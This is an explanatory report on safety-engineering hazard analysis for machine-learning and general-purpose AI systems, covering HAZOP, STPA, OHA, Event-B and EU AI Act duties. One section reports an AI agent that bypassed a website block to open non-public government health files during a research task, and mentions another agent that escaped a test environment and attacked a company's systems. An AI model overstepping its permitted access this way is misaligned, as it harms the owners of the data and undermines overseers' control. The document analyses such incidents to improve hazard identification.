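A drone trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, could produce an output that is accurate but unexpected. The drone may learn that banking left is a good way to avoid a collision. But when two aircraft meet head-on, the rules of the air require both to bank right. If the drone banks left and the other pilot obeys the rules, they may turn into each other's path. The function "avoid collisions" does not include the rule that makes the other aircraft's movements predictable.

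The line between expected and unexpected outputs is unclear. Smith and colleagues count the removed markings as expected although the training data did not include them, and they acknowledge that the groups' causes overlap. They use the distinction mainly to choose remedies. Developers can often prevent expected problems by changing the training data or objective, while unexpected problems are more likely to need monitoring during use. The researchers do not claim that their four groups are complete, and they intend assessors to use the groups alongside an analysis of failures.

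### From a hazard to a requirement on a model

Once assessors have found a hazard, engineers need to turn it into something that a model can learn and a tester can measure. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe a process for this called AMLAS. Engineers work through six stages:

1. Define the component's role and the conditions in which it has to be safe.
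2. Translate the system's safety requirements into requirements on the model.
3. Collect data that reflects those requirements.
4. Train the model.
5. Test it on data that it did not train on.
6. Check that it still meets the system's requirements once it is part of the system.

A problem at one stage can send engineers back to an earlier one. At the second stage, they have to show that the new requirements are equivalent to the original ones. This is difficult because each translation can lose part of the meaning.

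Consider a car that might enter a junction at speed because it missed a stop sign, one of the failures that Paterson and colleagues discuss. The safety requirement is "stop at every stop sign that applies to the car". To decide how early the detector has to report a sign, engineers can use the formula

distance = vt + v²/(2b)

where v is the car's speed, t is the delay before it brakes and b is how quickly it slows. At 14 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking of 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 31.5 metres. The engineers might therefore require the model to detect 99 per cent of stop signs in test images taken from 32 metres away.

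A model could meet this requirement and still leave the car unsafe, because the figure of 32 metres depends on an assumption about the road that the requirement no longer includes. On a wet road, where the car might slow at only 2 metres per second squared, it would need 56 metres to stop.

The percentage is also per image, whereas the car has to stop at signs. Suppose the camera takes ten usable images as the car approaches. If each image had an independent 1 per cent chance of failure, the chance of missing the sign in all ten would be 0.01¹⁰, which is negligible. But a branch that hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. If the failures all came from the same few signs, the car could miss one sign in a hundred with the same test score.

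The words "that applies to the car" are also missing. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a motorway sign meant only for vehicles taking the exit. A detector that reads the sign correctly but gets its location wrong could make the car stop suddenly on the main carriageway, and training it to find more signs would not fix this.

More meaning can be lost during training. A simple objective counts every wrong label equally, so mistaking a stop sign for a give-way sign receives the same penalty as the reverse. On the road, the first error is usually worse. Engineers can penalise the more dangerous error more heavily, but only if somebody has told them which one it is.

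Paterson and colleagues report uses of AMLAS in healthcare, road vehicles and aerospace. AMLAS is mainly for conventional models that learn from labelled examples. It starts from the safety requirements of the whole system, so it cannot make up for a hazard the earlier analysis missed. Molloy and McDermid wrote in 2022 that they knew of no analysis method that helped engineers find the safety requirements for learned perception, and they designed their version of HAZOP to do this.

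### A drone with no separate functions

Perception software has a recognisable job, but some developers use reinforcement learning to train one network for a whole mission, from sensor readings to movements, so no part of it corresponds to "avoid obstacles" or "land". In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapt STPA, the method that looks for unsafe control actions, to such networks. They train the network on the whole mission but divide it into phases to look for unsafe actions in each. They also test the network in simulation under disturbances such as wind, faulty sensors and slow motors.

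Their example is a small simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. They divided its mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. For obstacle avoidance, they listed four unsafe actions:

- failing to avoid an obstacle;
- making an avoidance manoeuvre when there is no obstacle;
- starting to avoid an obstacle too late;
- avoiding it too weakly.

The drone trained for 20 million time steps. The researchers then tested how often it could get past a tree in different winds.

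| Wind speed (metres per second) | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the drone succeeded in 90 per cent of flights. The researchers attributed most of the failures to manoeuvres of the wrong strength. Some of these manoeuvres were too strong, but the researchers' list of unsafe actions had included only ones that were too weak.

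The most useful result came from flights that counted as successes. The drone was supposed to stay at least 25 cm from every obstacle. In still air, with a single tree, it completed all 20 flights but sometimes came closer than that. A tester who worked only from "reach the other side of the tree" would have recorded a perfect score and missed the hazard, which is a state in which the drone could easily have hit the tree.

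Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those it was trained in, with obstacles of a constant size and wind of up to 4.5 metres per second. Their results do not support this. The drone broke the 25 cm limit even without wind, and at 4.5 metres per second it failed one flight in twenty. The perfect score in still air is also weak evidence, since a drone that fails 10 per cent of its flights would still complete 20 in a row about 12 per cent of the time.

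The choice of phases may hide other hazards. The researchers identified the phases from successful missions, which would not include what the drone does if someone is standing on the landing site or if it has to turn back with its package. They accept that dividing the mission into phases relies heavily on expert judgement, and that their tests could miss rare cases and anything the simulator does not reproduce.

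To improve the drone, the researchers added training in stronger winds and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. The penalty changes the meaning of the safety requirement, because "Stay at least 25 cm away" forbids the drone to come closer, while a penalty only reduces its reward for doing so. The drone may still come closer if a shorter route earns enough extra reward to outweigh the penalty. They have not yet published results for the retrained drone.

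## General-purpose models, whose function is not fixed

Unlike the forest drone, a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot or software agent, has no single mission. One customer uses it to explain a tax form and another to write hospital software, and the developers may learn of a use only after people already depend on it.

An FHA of such a model still needs a function statement, and the obvious candidate is "answer requests helpfully". For this function, the guideword "none" produces the entry "no answer", "late" produces "slow answer", "more" produces "answer that gives away too much", and "other than" produces "wrong answer". These entries would fit any chatbot, and assessors can't rate their severity because a wrong answer might concern the year of a film or the dose of a heart drug.

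The assessors could list tasks instead. If the function is "work out a child's dose of paracetamol", the guideword "more" suggests an overdose, which a team can rate and guard against. But no list would cover every task. A thousand tasks and seven guidewords give 7,000 prompts, and the next user may still bring a task that isn't listed. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, considered HAZOP for AI agents and set it aside because it assumes a process with well-defined steps, each with a clear design intent.

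### Khlaaf's case for assessing one application at a time

In 2023, Khlaaf proposed that assessors stop trying to judge a general-purpose model as a whole. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Safety concerns the harm a system can do to its surroundings, including harm it does while meeting its intent.
2. The likelihood and severity of that harm depend on where people use the system, who they are and what they use it for.
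3. Assessors therefore cannot judge the risk without an operating envelope, a statement of the conditions in which the system should behave properly.
4. A general-purpose model comes without an envelope, and it has too many possible applications for anyone to assess them together.
5. So each intended application needs its own ODD and its own risk assessment.

She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, not "vehicles" in general. On this view, evaluators can assess a model for one task even if developers have not worked out how to evaluate it for every conceivable task.

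An ODD for a car lists things like weather and types of road, which are no use for a chatbot, so Khlaaf drew up new categories. The right-hand column below shows how she fills them in for a neural network that detects skin cancer.

| Category | What it covers | Skin-cancer entry |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | 17 suggested fields, such as law, finance and human health | Human health |
| Users and agents | People who use the model, own or label its data, supervise it, or are its subjects | End user |
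| Vector | The part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the training data or the interface | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | 19 suggestions, such as age, disability and race | Race |
| Assets | Things the organisation has to protect, such as data, staff and computing power | Data |

The hazard in this entry is a training set that represents some groups of patients poorly. The trigger is using the network on someone whose skin is not white, and the effect is a greater risk that it misses a cancer or calls it benign. Khlaaf rates the severity "critical" and the frequency "probable". She also calls estimating the probability of such failures an open problem, so "probable" is more a placeholder than a measured frequency.

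An assessor working from the function "classify skin lesions" would soon think of a wrong classification. The extra columns lead the assessor to ask whose lesions the network gets wrong, and so to consider the training data. In another of Khlaaf's entries, people who label data may suffer lasting distress from reading material that promotes hatred of their own gender identity. An assessor working from the finished model's function would be unlikely to think of them.

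However, a skin-cancer network has a fixed function, and so does the car software in a third entry, so neither shows how the method copes with a model that has none. The categories also create a large grid of their own. Khlaaf wants assessors to go through every category and subcategory and consider how they interact. With a single application and a single vector, eight kinds of people, 19 characteristics and seven assets already give 1,064 combinations. (In the skin-cancer entry, strictly speaking, the poor training set is a cause. The dangerous state is a clinic using the network on patients whose cancers it tends to miss.)

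### Three objections

The company that makes a general-purpose model can write terms of use, but it often has little control over what its customers build. Khlaaf allows for this, since she intends her framework partly for organisations that use AI they did not develop. These organisations may still be unable to remove a hazard they identify. For example, a clinic that discovers a model gives poor advice about children cannot retrain the model.

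*As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (EIN Presswire, 2025), a press release for an Australian report on AI law, says the 64 experts consulted thought the medical and aviation regulators were well placed to handle AI in their own fields but found nobody in charge of risks from general-purpose models. Greg Sadler, the report's lead author, compared this to making drivers install their own airbags. The report was arguing for new regulation, but the gap it describes is a real problem for a method that divides the work by application, because a hazard common to every application can be left without an assessor.

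Some hazards do exist in every application. If a model can guide a novice through making a chemical weapon, it can probably do so whether a company has built it into a chemistry tutor or a shopping assistant. Khlaaf anticipates this objection and argues that a risk shared by several domains can still have a different source and different consequences in each. That is true of biased advice, which does different harm in a bank than in a hospital, but much less true of the weapon, because the victims are the same whichever product gave the instructions.

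The remaining objection is that a badly stated goal can itself be a source of danger. Khlaaf treats alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue human goals and values, as a matter of meeting requirements, and says that safety engineers have to look beyond those. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who come from safety assurance, say in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that it is well established that goal misspecification is a hazard. The two positions are closer than they sound, because both can lead to the same hazard being listed. If developers reward an agent for finding answers and forget to forbid breaking into computers, an alignment researcher will say that they misspecified its goal, and Khlaaf could say that they left out a safety requirement.

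Together, the objections weaken Khlaaf's third premise without refuting it. Assessors need to know the application to rate most hazards, but they can identify some hazards without knowing it, such as "gives weapon instructions to anyone who asks". Assessing each application is therefore necessary but probably not enough. Khlaaf herself says that assessors should not rely on hazard analysis alone, and she names STPA among the other methods they need.

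### Starting from losses

In STPA, analysts first identify what the stakeholders could lose, then map who or what controls each part of the system. They can do both without a complete list of the model's tasks.

Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three systems: a statistical model that warns doctors of infection in premature babies, a learned controller for insulin pumps, and software that generates images from text. For the image software, they studied how artists use it to make storyboards for videos, and interviewed or ran a workshop with artists and model developers. They listed six losses, none of them an injury. These losses included lost creativity, lost diversity and damage to reputation, which a team looking for malfunctions would be unlikely to list.

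Their analysis also found hazards that depend on an organisation's rules. The infection warning is advice as long as doctors can ignore it. If a hospital requires them to follow it, the software in effect controls the treatment, although nobody has changed its code or its stated function. The analysis found other hazards that arise when developers retrain a model or people find new uses for it but the safeguards stay the same.

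Even so, the researchers had to narrow the application. They found that a boundary around "use of the demo" was too vague to tell whether anyone inside it could control a given hazard, so they drew it around making and sharing one kind of output, such as a storyboard. They could then ask about the artist's prompts, the filters that block harmful images and the decision to publish. Khlaaf does much the same. Analysts who start from losses don't need to list the model's tasks, but at some point they still have to say what people are using it for.

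Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) also used STPA to study loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Their paper, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, gives prompts for finding its causes in each part of a control loop: the controller, the process it controls, and the sensors and actuators between them. They stress that a system could become dangerous even if every AI in it works exactly as its developers trained it to. The prompts cover a simple loop in normal operation and leave out groups of agents, AI that improves itself, and alignment, meaning whether the AI's goals are the right ones.

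Carlucci and colleagues examined more of the organisation. They imagined a typical AI company, based on published safety policies, reports and laws, whose engineers use a coding agent on the company's own software. They then applied STPA and two related methods, STECA and FRAM. STECA is used to check a description of how an organisation means to work for missing responsibilities. FRAM is used to trace how ordinary variations in people's work can together become dangerous.

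With STECA, the researchers found about 50 gaps. The public documents describe incident reporting and the power to pause or restrict a model, but don't name anyone to carry out either. They name someone who can widen a model's deployment but no one who can narrow it. With STPA, the researchers found that staff could correctly decide to stop an agent but act too late, because the warning reached them slowly or approval took too long. Their FRAM analysis suggested that a company could replace its model overnight and leave its monitoring tuned to the old one. No test of the model alone would have revealed these problems, because they concern the people and procedures around it.

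The findings are still only candidates. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, so they could not tell whether the gaps exist inside any company or only in its published documents. They also say that other analysts might have drawn the system differently and found other hazards, and that they used language models to suggest some of the scenarios. FRAM assumes that everyone is trying to do the job properly, which might not hold for an agent that worked against its overseers. Carlucci and colleagues also kept the descriptions deliberately coarse, putting everything the agent does under one FRAM function, "to generate and execute code changes". That is enough to connect the agent to its reviewers, but a security engineer would have to divide the function up to find out which changes are dangerous.

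### Starting from dangerous capabilities

The leading AI developers mostly start instead by asking what a model could do in the wrong circumstances, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and set a level of ability at which they will add safeguards. In August 2025, for example, Google warned that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had enough knowledge of some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios to reach an "early alert" threshold. The definition, as EIN Presswire quotes it, includes being able to "significantly assist a low-resourced actor".

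This helps with a general-purpose model because the developer controls the model and can test it before anyone has thought of an application. The weapon hazard goes on the list once, with an owner who can act on it, instead of appearing in many separate assessments or in none.

But the thresholds cover harm from too much ability, and a model can also harm people because it has too little. Khlaaf's skin-cancer network would pass every test for dangerous capabilities, as would a chatbot that does not know two drugs are unsafe together.

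Feakins and colleagues examined how researchers and developers use such evidence in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. They found that the arguments focus on catastrophes, which one influential paper defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether, under that definition, goal misspecification that is present in both small and large deployments of a model becomes a hazard only when the expected damage passes a billion dollars. Engineers normally list hazards before rating their severity, but a severity threshold in the definition excludes some hazards before anyone has rated them.

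They also object that many of these safety cases start too late, arguing that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing dangerous in it. The safety case for an aircraft engine rests on decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds at it are only one part. A company that begins its analysis with a finished model has also given up the cheapest remedies, such as changing the training data.

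A developer that lists only catastrophes can leave out harms caused by its own safeguards. In an example from Feakins and colleagues, a developer cannot remove every dangerous fact about weapons from its training data, so it trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. The same training can make the model more inclined to flatter its users and agree with them, which may cause psychological harm. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the developer record this as a risk it has chosen to accept.

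Their critique is stronger on process than on finding hazards. Their sketch of a better safety case adds controls from training through to use after release, but it covers the same two dangers as the work they criticise: help with weapons, and a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. They do not offer a method for finding other hazards.

### The breach of an Australian health portal

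On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI was running an internal test in which the agent had to find information about public spending on medicines. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent first used the site normally. When the site blocked access to some information, the agent bypassed the block and opened files that were not public. These contained overall health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. Ministers called the impact relatively minor and the intrusion unacceptable.

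The public accounts describe the agent's task but do not mention a hazard analysis of the test, so the table shows only what assessors would probably have found from each starting point.

| Starting point | Wording | Would assessors have listed the break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer requests helpfully | Only within something like "does harm while helping" |
| Task | Find out what Australia spends on medicines | Probably not; the guidewords suggest a missing, wrong or late figure |
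| Component | Request pages from websites and read the replies | Probably; "more than intended" suggests requests for files the site has refused |
| ODD | Research using public web pages only | Yes, as operation outside the stated conditions |
| Losses | Damage to anyone's data or systems | Yes, if the team counts losses to outsiders |
| Capability | Able to carry out a major cyberattack | Only as a much larger event |

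The agent was given its job at the level of the task, which is one of the worst levels at which to look for hazards. A function statement leaves out how the system does something. This is harmless for a brake, because engineers decide how it works and analyse the mechanism later. An agent chooses its own steps while it is working, so it fulfils the function equally well whether it gets a correct figure from a public page or by breaking in. Assessors would have needed the UK Ministry of Defence's extra question about what hazards arise when a function works normally. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, made a similar point about testing in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, saying that evaluators should look at the methods agents use as well as whether they complete the task.

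Philip Torr, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, had already described a related incident to Scientific American as a problem of "misspecified goals". In that incident, an OpenAI agent got out of a closed security test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The phrase also fits the Medicare case if nothing in the agent's goal ruled out forcing its way in. But Torr was diagnosing an incident after it happened, and an assessor who lists "misspecified goal" beforehand still has to work out what is missing from the goal.

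An ODD could have set the missing limit if someone had written one. Khlaaf asks for an assessment of each intended use, but a company might not think of an internal test as a use. Her "assets" category doesn't cover these files, because it is for what the organisation itself has to protect and the files belonged to a government. The entry "data owner" in her list of people is a better reminder to consider them.

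The STPA work on loss of control also leaves out some losses. Carlucci and colleagues define losses from the developer's point of view and consider only the company itself, so their list would need another entry for other people's computers. Their method is more useful for analysing how the intrusion was reported. OpenAI noticed it in August, during a review of its models' behaviour, and told Australia on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event, by writing to a public mailbox for disclosures. "Report incidents" was one of the tasks for which Carlucci and colleagues found no named owner in companies' public documents. Applying guidewords to "find out what Australia spends on medicines" would not identify late reporting as a hazard.

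The government's own systems had not detected the intrusion either, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that in November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted a review's recommendation that AI companies be required to report such incidents. He plans to introduce legislation in 2027, along with a regulator that can test models itself.

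### Purpose and misuse in European law

The European Union's AI Act specifies two levels of description. For "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, the starting point is the *intended purpose*. This is the use the provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents, including its context and conditions. The provider has to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system for that purpose.

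Companies therefore write the function statement that limits their own hazard analysis, which gives them a reason to make it narrow. For high-risk systems, the Act counters this by requiring companies to consider *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, if a chatbot sold "for general information" is classed as high-risk, the company cannot ignore the people who will obviously ask it about their medicines.

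An incident like the Medicare breach does not fit well under misuse, because looking up public spending is a proper use of a research agent and the danger came from how the agent did it. In a high-risk system, the break-in would count as a risk of the intended purpose, and an assessor who considers only wrong answers could miss it.

The Act regulates general-purpose models mainly by capability. Providers must document the tasks they intend a model to perform, but the heavier duties depend on whether it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must then assess and reduce "systemic" risks, large-scale risks specific to such capabilities. A voluntary code of practice includes loss of control among them. The code's definition of loss of control, which Barrett and colleagues quote, also covers a model that people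 can still switch off but can no longer reliably change.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of the high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Whether the high-risk duties bind a particular provider yet depends on that amendment.

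Both levels of assessment apply when somebody gives a general-purpose system a specific job. If a recruitment firm repurposes a general chatbot to sort job applications, the Act treats the firm as the provider of a high-risk system. The firm then has to state the purpose and analyse its risks, much as Khlaaf proposed, while the company that trained the underlying model remains responsible for assessing what the model can do.

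## Checking a hazard list against a fixed vocabulary

A firm that has stated what its chatbot is for still has to show that it has listed the hazards. The most it can show is that its list is complete relative to a vocabulary or criterion fixed in advance. Safety engineers have several methods for this, developed mostly on trains, cars and locked doors. The methods differ in what they fix: the words for describing a railway, the conditions in which a controller acts, the events in a mathematical model, or the kinds of accident a car can have.

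### A railway in three relations

Ontological Hazard Analysis (OHA), the procedure from Ladkin's group, begins by describing the system in a simple vocabulary called Level 0, which names objects, their properties and the relations between them. According to *Dependable Risk Analysis for Systems with E/E/PE Components*, by Stuphorn, Sieker and Ladkin, this vocabulary must allow only a finite number of different statements, few enough for engineers to consider them all. Everyone involved must be able to agree on which statements are safety requirements, and those requirements must be enough to make the system safe. The researchers admit that choosing such a vocabulary takes skill and that the method depends on the choice.

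Sieker applied OHA to German rules for lightly used single-track railways, which often have no signals. A dispatcher makes sure that a section of track is free before letting a train enter it, and the dispatcher and the train crews rely entirely on messages. Level 0 has two kinds of object, trains and blocks (sections of track), and three relations:

- a train is in a block;
- a train may occupy a block under central responsibility, which is the normal case;
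- a train may occupy a block under local responsibility, which is a special case.

For two trains and one block, the researchers started with 256 statements. About two dozen of these differed in meaning, and six were safety requirements. One of the six is that if a train is in a block, no other train may occupy that block under central responsibility.

The paper does not explain where the number 256 comes from. Three yes-or-no facts can be combined into 2⁸, or 256, logically different statements. But two trains and three relations give six such facts, which can be combined into 2⁶⁴ statements, about 18 billion billion. The researchers must have restricted the combinations they considered, so their list is complete only within that restriction and the chosen vocabulary.

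The six requirements also overlap. Three of them are:

- a train in a block without local responsibility is there under central responsibility;
- if one train has local responsibility for a block, another cannot have central responsibility for it;
- if one train has central responsibility for a block, another cannot have it too.

A train in the block must be under either central or local responsibility, and either one rules out central responsibility for a second train. The requirement quoted earlier therefore follows from these three. The repetition is harmless, but it makes the number of entries a poor guide to how much a list covers. None of the six forbids two trains from sharing a block if both are under local responsibility. The rules allow this in special circumstances, when safety presumably depends on the crews.

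The team then adds detail. At each new level, it defines every old term in the new vocabulary, translates the old requirements and looks for new ones.

| Level | What it adds | Safety requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Trains and blocks | 6 |
| 1 | Stations and the tracks inside them | 12 |
| 2 | Requests for clearance, answers to them, and known obstructions | 2 new ones |
| 3 | Messages between train and dispatcher | Carried down from the levels above |

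The hazards at Level 2 are violations of the new requirements. For example, one requirement is that the dispatcher must not clear a train for a block if another train already has clearance for it, so one hazard is that two trains have clearance for the same block at once.

The group then turned the Level 3 description into two communicating programs, one for the driver and one for the dispatcher. Phil Thornley of SparkSure wrote them in SPARK, a programming language designed for proofs, and proved that the code matches Level 3. A reviewer can therefore trace any rule in the code back to the statement about trains and blocks that it came from. According to the researchers, the remaining risk lies in the compiler, the hardware, the communications and the people using the system.

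That claim covers only what the vocabulary can describe. Level 0 has no word for a fallen tree. Level 2 adds "no obstructions are known", which could cover a reported tree but not one that nobody has seen. The students in Vilela's train experiment, who had no formal vocabulary, thought of broken rails and wild animals straight away.

Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, accepts this limit. In his example, engineers write requirements for a stable door and a horse that might bolt. To achieve relative completeness, they must decide whether to shut the door before the horse bolts, because their language can express that question. They need not consider a hinge lubricant that gives off poison, which Ladkin thinks is best left for them to discover later.

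### A vocabulary that has to grow

The railway was an unusually straightforward case. In the *Preface* (2017) to a textbook on these methods, Ladkin wishes every application could go as smoothly as Sieker's.

Stuphorn's did not. He analysed a communication bus, the shared wiring that carries messages between a car's pedals, steering wheel, brakes and other devices. His first vocabulary had three objects, ten properties and one relation. Combining these 14 terms with 13 guidewords gave 182 possible deviations, of which 59 made sense. (The paper's table of guidewords has 14 entries, which would give 196.)

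He then tried to write the deviations in the vocabulary itself. "Information is reversely transmitted", for instance, became

output = inverse(input)

This makes duplicates easier to spot, because two differently worded deviations may turn into the same formula. It also exposed gaps in the vocabulary. The guidewords had led him to deviations such as missing shielding, but there was no term for shielding. He added terms and repeated the exercise twice.

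| Round | Objects | Properties | Relations | Deviations the vocabulary could express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 10 | 1 | 32% |
| Second | 6 | 31 | 2 | 84% |
| Third | 6 | 45 | 3 | 95% |

The railway engineers started with a vocabulary and checked the hazard list against it. For the bus, Stuphorn kept listing deviations that the vocabulary did not yet cover, and at the end one deviation in twenty was still outside it. He found those deviations using the guidewords and his own knowledge, and checking them against the vocabulary showed him which ones he could not yet define.

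For each deviation, Stuphorn drew a small diagram of its possible causes, and a group of students merged the diagrams into a fault tree with about 150 events. The researchers say the exercise showed that the conversion works, but that they would not necessarily trust the result. The students left out causes in the specification, reasoning that engineers would correct those before building anything. That assumption is optimistic, since Ladkin himself cites studies in which most incidents with mission-critical systems involved inadequate requirements.

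Ladkin later worked through the top level of a similar bus in *OHA-Beispiel* (2010), a textbook chapter. His objects are the bus, the messages, and the controllers that connect each device to the bus. Much of the work is defining what can go wrong. A message is lost, for example, if a controller has sent it, the intended receiver has not received it, and it is no longer on the bus. Without the last condition, every message still on its way would count as lost.

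The chapter's final list for this level has ten hazards, although the text gives the number as eight. It also omits two that Ladkin had noticed earlier: a controller that is not attached to the bus (the list has only "intermittently attached") and a "phantom" message that nobody sent, such as a command to brake. The vocabulary can express both, since a phantom is a message that a controller has received and none has sent. So the inventor of the method, working on a small teaching example, produced a list that was incomplete by his own criterion. The fixed vocabulary makes the omissions easy to prove, which would be much harder with an ordinary list from a meeting.

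Ladkin reports that a hazard missed at one level tends to be found at a later one, though he says he has no theoretical grounds for expecting this. It is plausible for the unattached controller, because engineers will eventually have to describe how the plug fits. But a hazard will not be found if describing it requires a word that nobody ever adds to the vocabulary.

OHA is also demanding. Ladkin needed a year, with some help, to become fluent in the formal language he used for his earlier proofs. The group's third case, a security analysis of a system for downloading software to cars, took 18 person-months. The people who developed the method carried out all three case studies, which leaves the studies open to the complaint Rae made in the mailing-list exchange about evidence in which "people of our choosing" apply a technique to "a problem of our choosing". The railway case does show that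 a team can carry a complete set of requirements from a simple description down to code, at least when the subject is a set of dispatching rules.

### Opening the doors of a train

STPA fixes something else, the conditions in which somebody gives a command. Leveson and Thomas divide the method into four steps:

1. State the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with the commands and the feedback.
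3. Find the control actions that would be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about.

A controller in the diagram can be a program, a driver or a manager. This lets analysts include causes like those at the Texas City oil refinery, where, according to *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), the company discouraged staff from reporting safety problems.

At the third step, analysts consider four ways for a command to be unsafe. The controller fails to give it when it is needed, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The words "needed" and "dangerous" leave a lot to the analysts' imagination. Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, made the step more systematic by splitting each unsafe control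 action into four parts:

- the controller, such as the door controller of a train;
- the type, such as "gives" or "does not give";
- the control action, such as the command to open the doors;
- the context, such as "while the train is moving".

The context consists of variables, each with a short list of values. Analysts can therefore generate every possible context by multiplying:

cases for one command = types × values of variable 1 × values of variable 2 × …

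Three hazards for the train are that the doors close on somebody in the doorway, that they are open while the train is moving or away from a platform, and that passengers cannot get out in an emergency. If the analysts choose three variables, each with two values (whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform, and whether there is an emergency), there are eight contexts, and 16 cases for the command to open the doors.

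| Train | Position | Emergency | Command given | Command not given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | At platform | No | Hazard | – |
| Moving | At platform | Yes | Hazard | Hazard |
| Moving | Elsewhere | No | Hazard | – |
| Moving | Elsewhere | Yes | Hazard | Hazard |
| Stopped | At platform | No | – | – |
| Stopped | At platform | Yes | – | Hazard |
| Stopped | Elsewhere | No | Hazard | – |
| Stopped | Elsewhere | Yes | Hazard | Hazard |

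Ten of the 16 cases are hazardous. In three of the eight contexts, the controller causes a hazard whatever it does. If there is a fire on a moving train, opening the doors lets people fall out and keeping them shut traps people inside. No rule for the doors alone can resolve this, so the designers also have to consider the brakes. If the train has stopped in a tunnel, they have to decide whether evacuating passengers onto the track is safer than keeping them on board, and perhaps how to halt other trains first. A team that started from the function "open the doors at stations" would have had little reason to discuss either case.

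If the analysts leave out the emergency variable, the table shrinks to four contexts and eight cases, and the column for "command not given" no longer contains any hazards. The analysts would conclude that a controller that never opens the doors is safe. The table would have no blank cell to show the omission, just as an FHA grid has none for a missing function.

The full table has a similar fault. It lists a train standing at a platform with no emergency as safe whether or not the command comes. But if the doors are closing on a passenger, failing to reopen them is the first of the three hazards. The table has no variable for a person in the doorway, and adding one doubles the cases to 32. The analysts could have caught this omission by checking their variables against their hazard list, which includes the word "doorway". That check would not reveal a missing variable for which side of the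 train the platform is on, because none of the three hazards mentions sides. Yet opening the doors on the wrong side can make passengers fall onto the track.

The table describes the train's actual state, not what its sensors report. The train sliding on ice with locked wheels therefore belongs in the rows for a moving train, where opening the doors is a hazard. At the fourth step, analysts ask how the controller could still give the command to open the doors, and a speed reading of zero is one answer.

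Listing every combination of values works well for train doors because a few variables describe most of what matters. It is harder for a car in traffic, where twenty yes-or-no variables would give over a million contexts for each command. Analysts can merge rows when one value settles the answer. For example, opening the doors of a moving train is hazardous whatever the other values are. But each time analysts merge rows, they are judging that the other variables don't matter. The analysts of the forest drone made a related choice when they divided its mission into three phases.

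### Proof between levels

Ladkin's group proved that each level of the railway description was faithful to the one above. Engineers can do the same in Event-B, a mathematical notation for modelling systems. An Event-B model has variables, events that change them, and an *invariant*, a statement that must always be true. Each event has a *guard*, the condition in which it can happen. For every event, engineers prove that

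invariant and guard ⇒ invariant still true afterwards

If the invariant is true at the start and every event preserves it, it is always true. Engineers then write a more detailed model and prove that it allows only behavior the simpler model already allowed. The detailed model therefore keeps the simpler model's invariant, and the engineers can add others.

SHARCS, short for Systematic Hierarchical Analysis of Requirements for Critical Systems, combines this with hazard analysis in the style of STPA. Suppose a team is designing a secure room whose top-level invariant is "everyone in the room has permission to be there". The analysts ask what could go wrong with the event "a person enters". Obviously, somebody could enter without permission. To prevent this, the designers add a door and require it to open only for people with permission. Then they try to prove that this requirement is enough.

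The proof fails because a second person could walk in behind the first. This is a hazard, so the analysts have to change the door or assume that people enter one at a time. Once the proof succeeds, they repeat the process for the door, asking how it could open for the wrong person, and add a lock and a card reader, each with its own requirements. The components at each level are there to address hazards found at the level above, and the proof checks that their requirements still satisfy the higher-level ones.

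The proof covers every possible sequence of the events in the model. If the model has no event for climbing through a window, the proof does not cover entry through windows. It also covers only the invariants the team wrote. A door that never opens keeps out everyone without permission but would trap people in a fire. The proof would still succeed unless the team had added a requirement about getting out. Similarly, the train table without an emergency variable did not identify doors that stay shut as a hazard.

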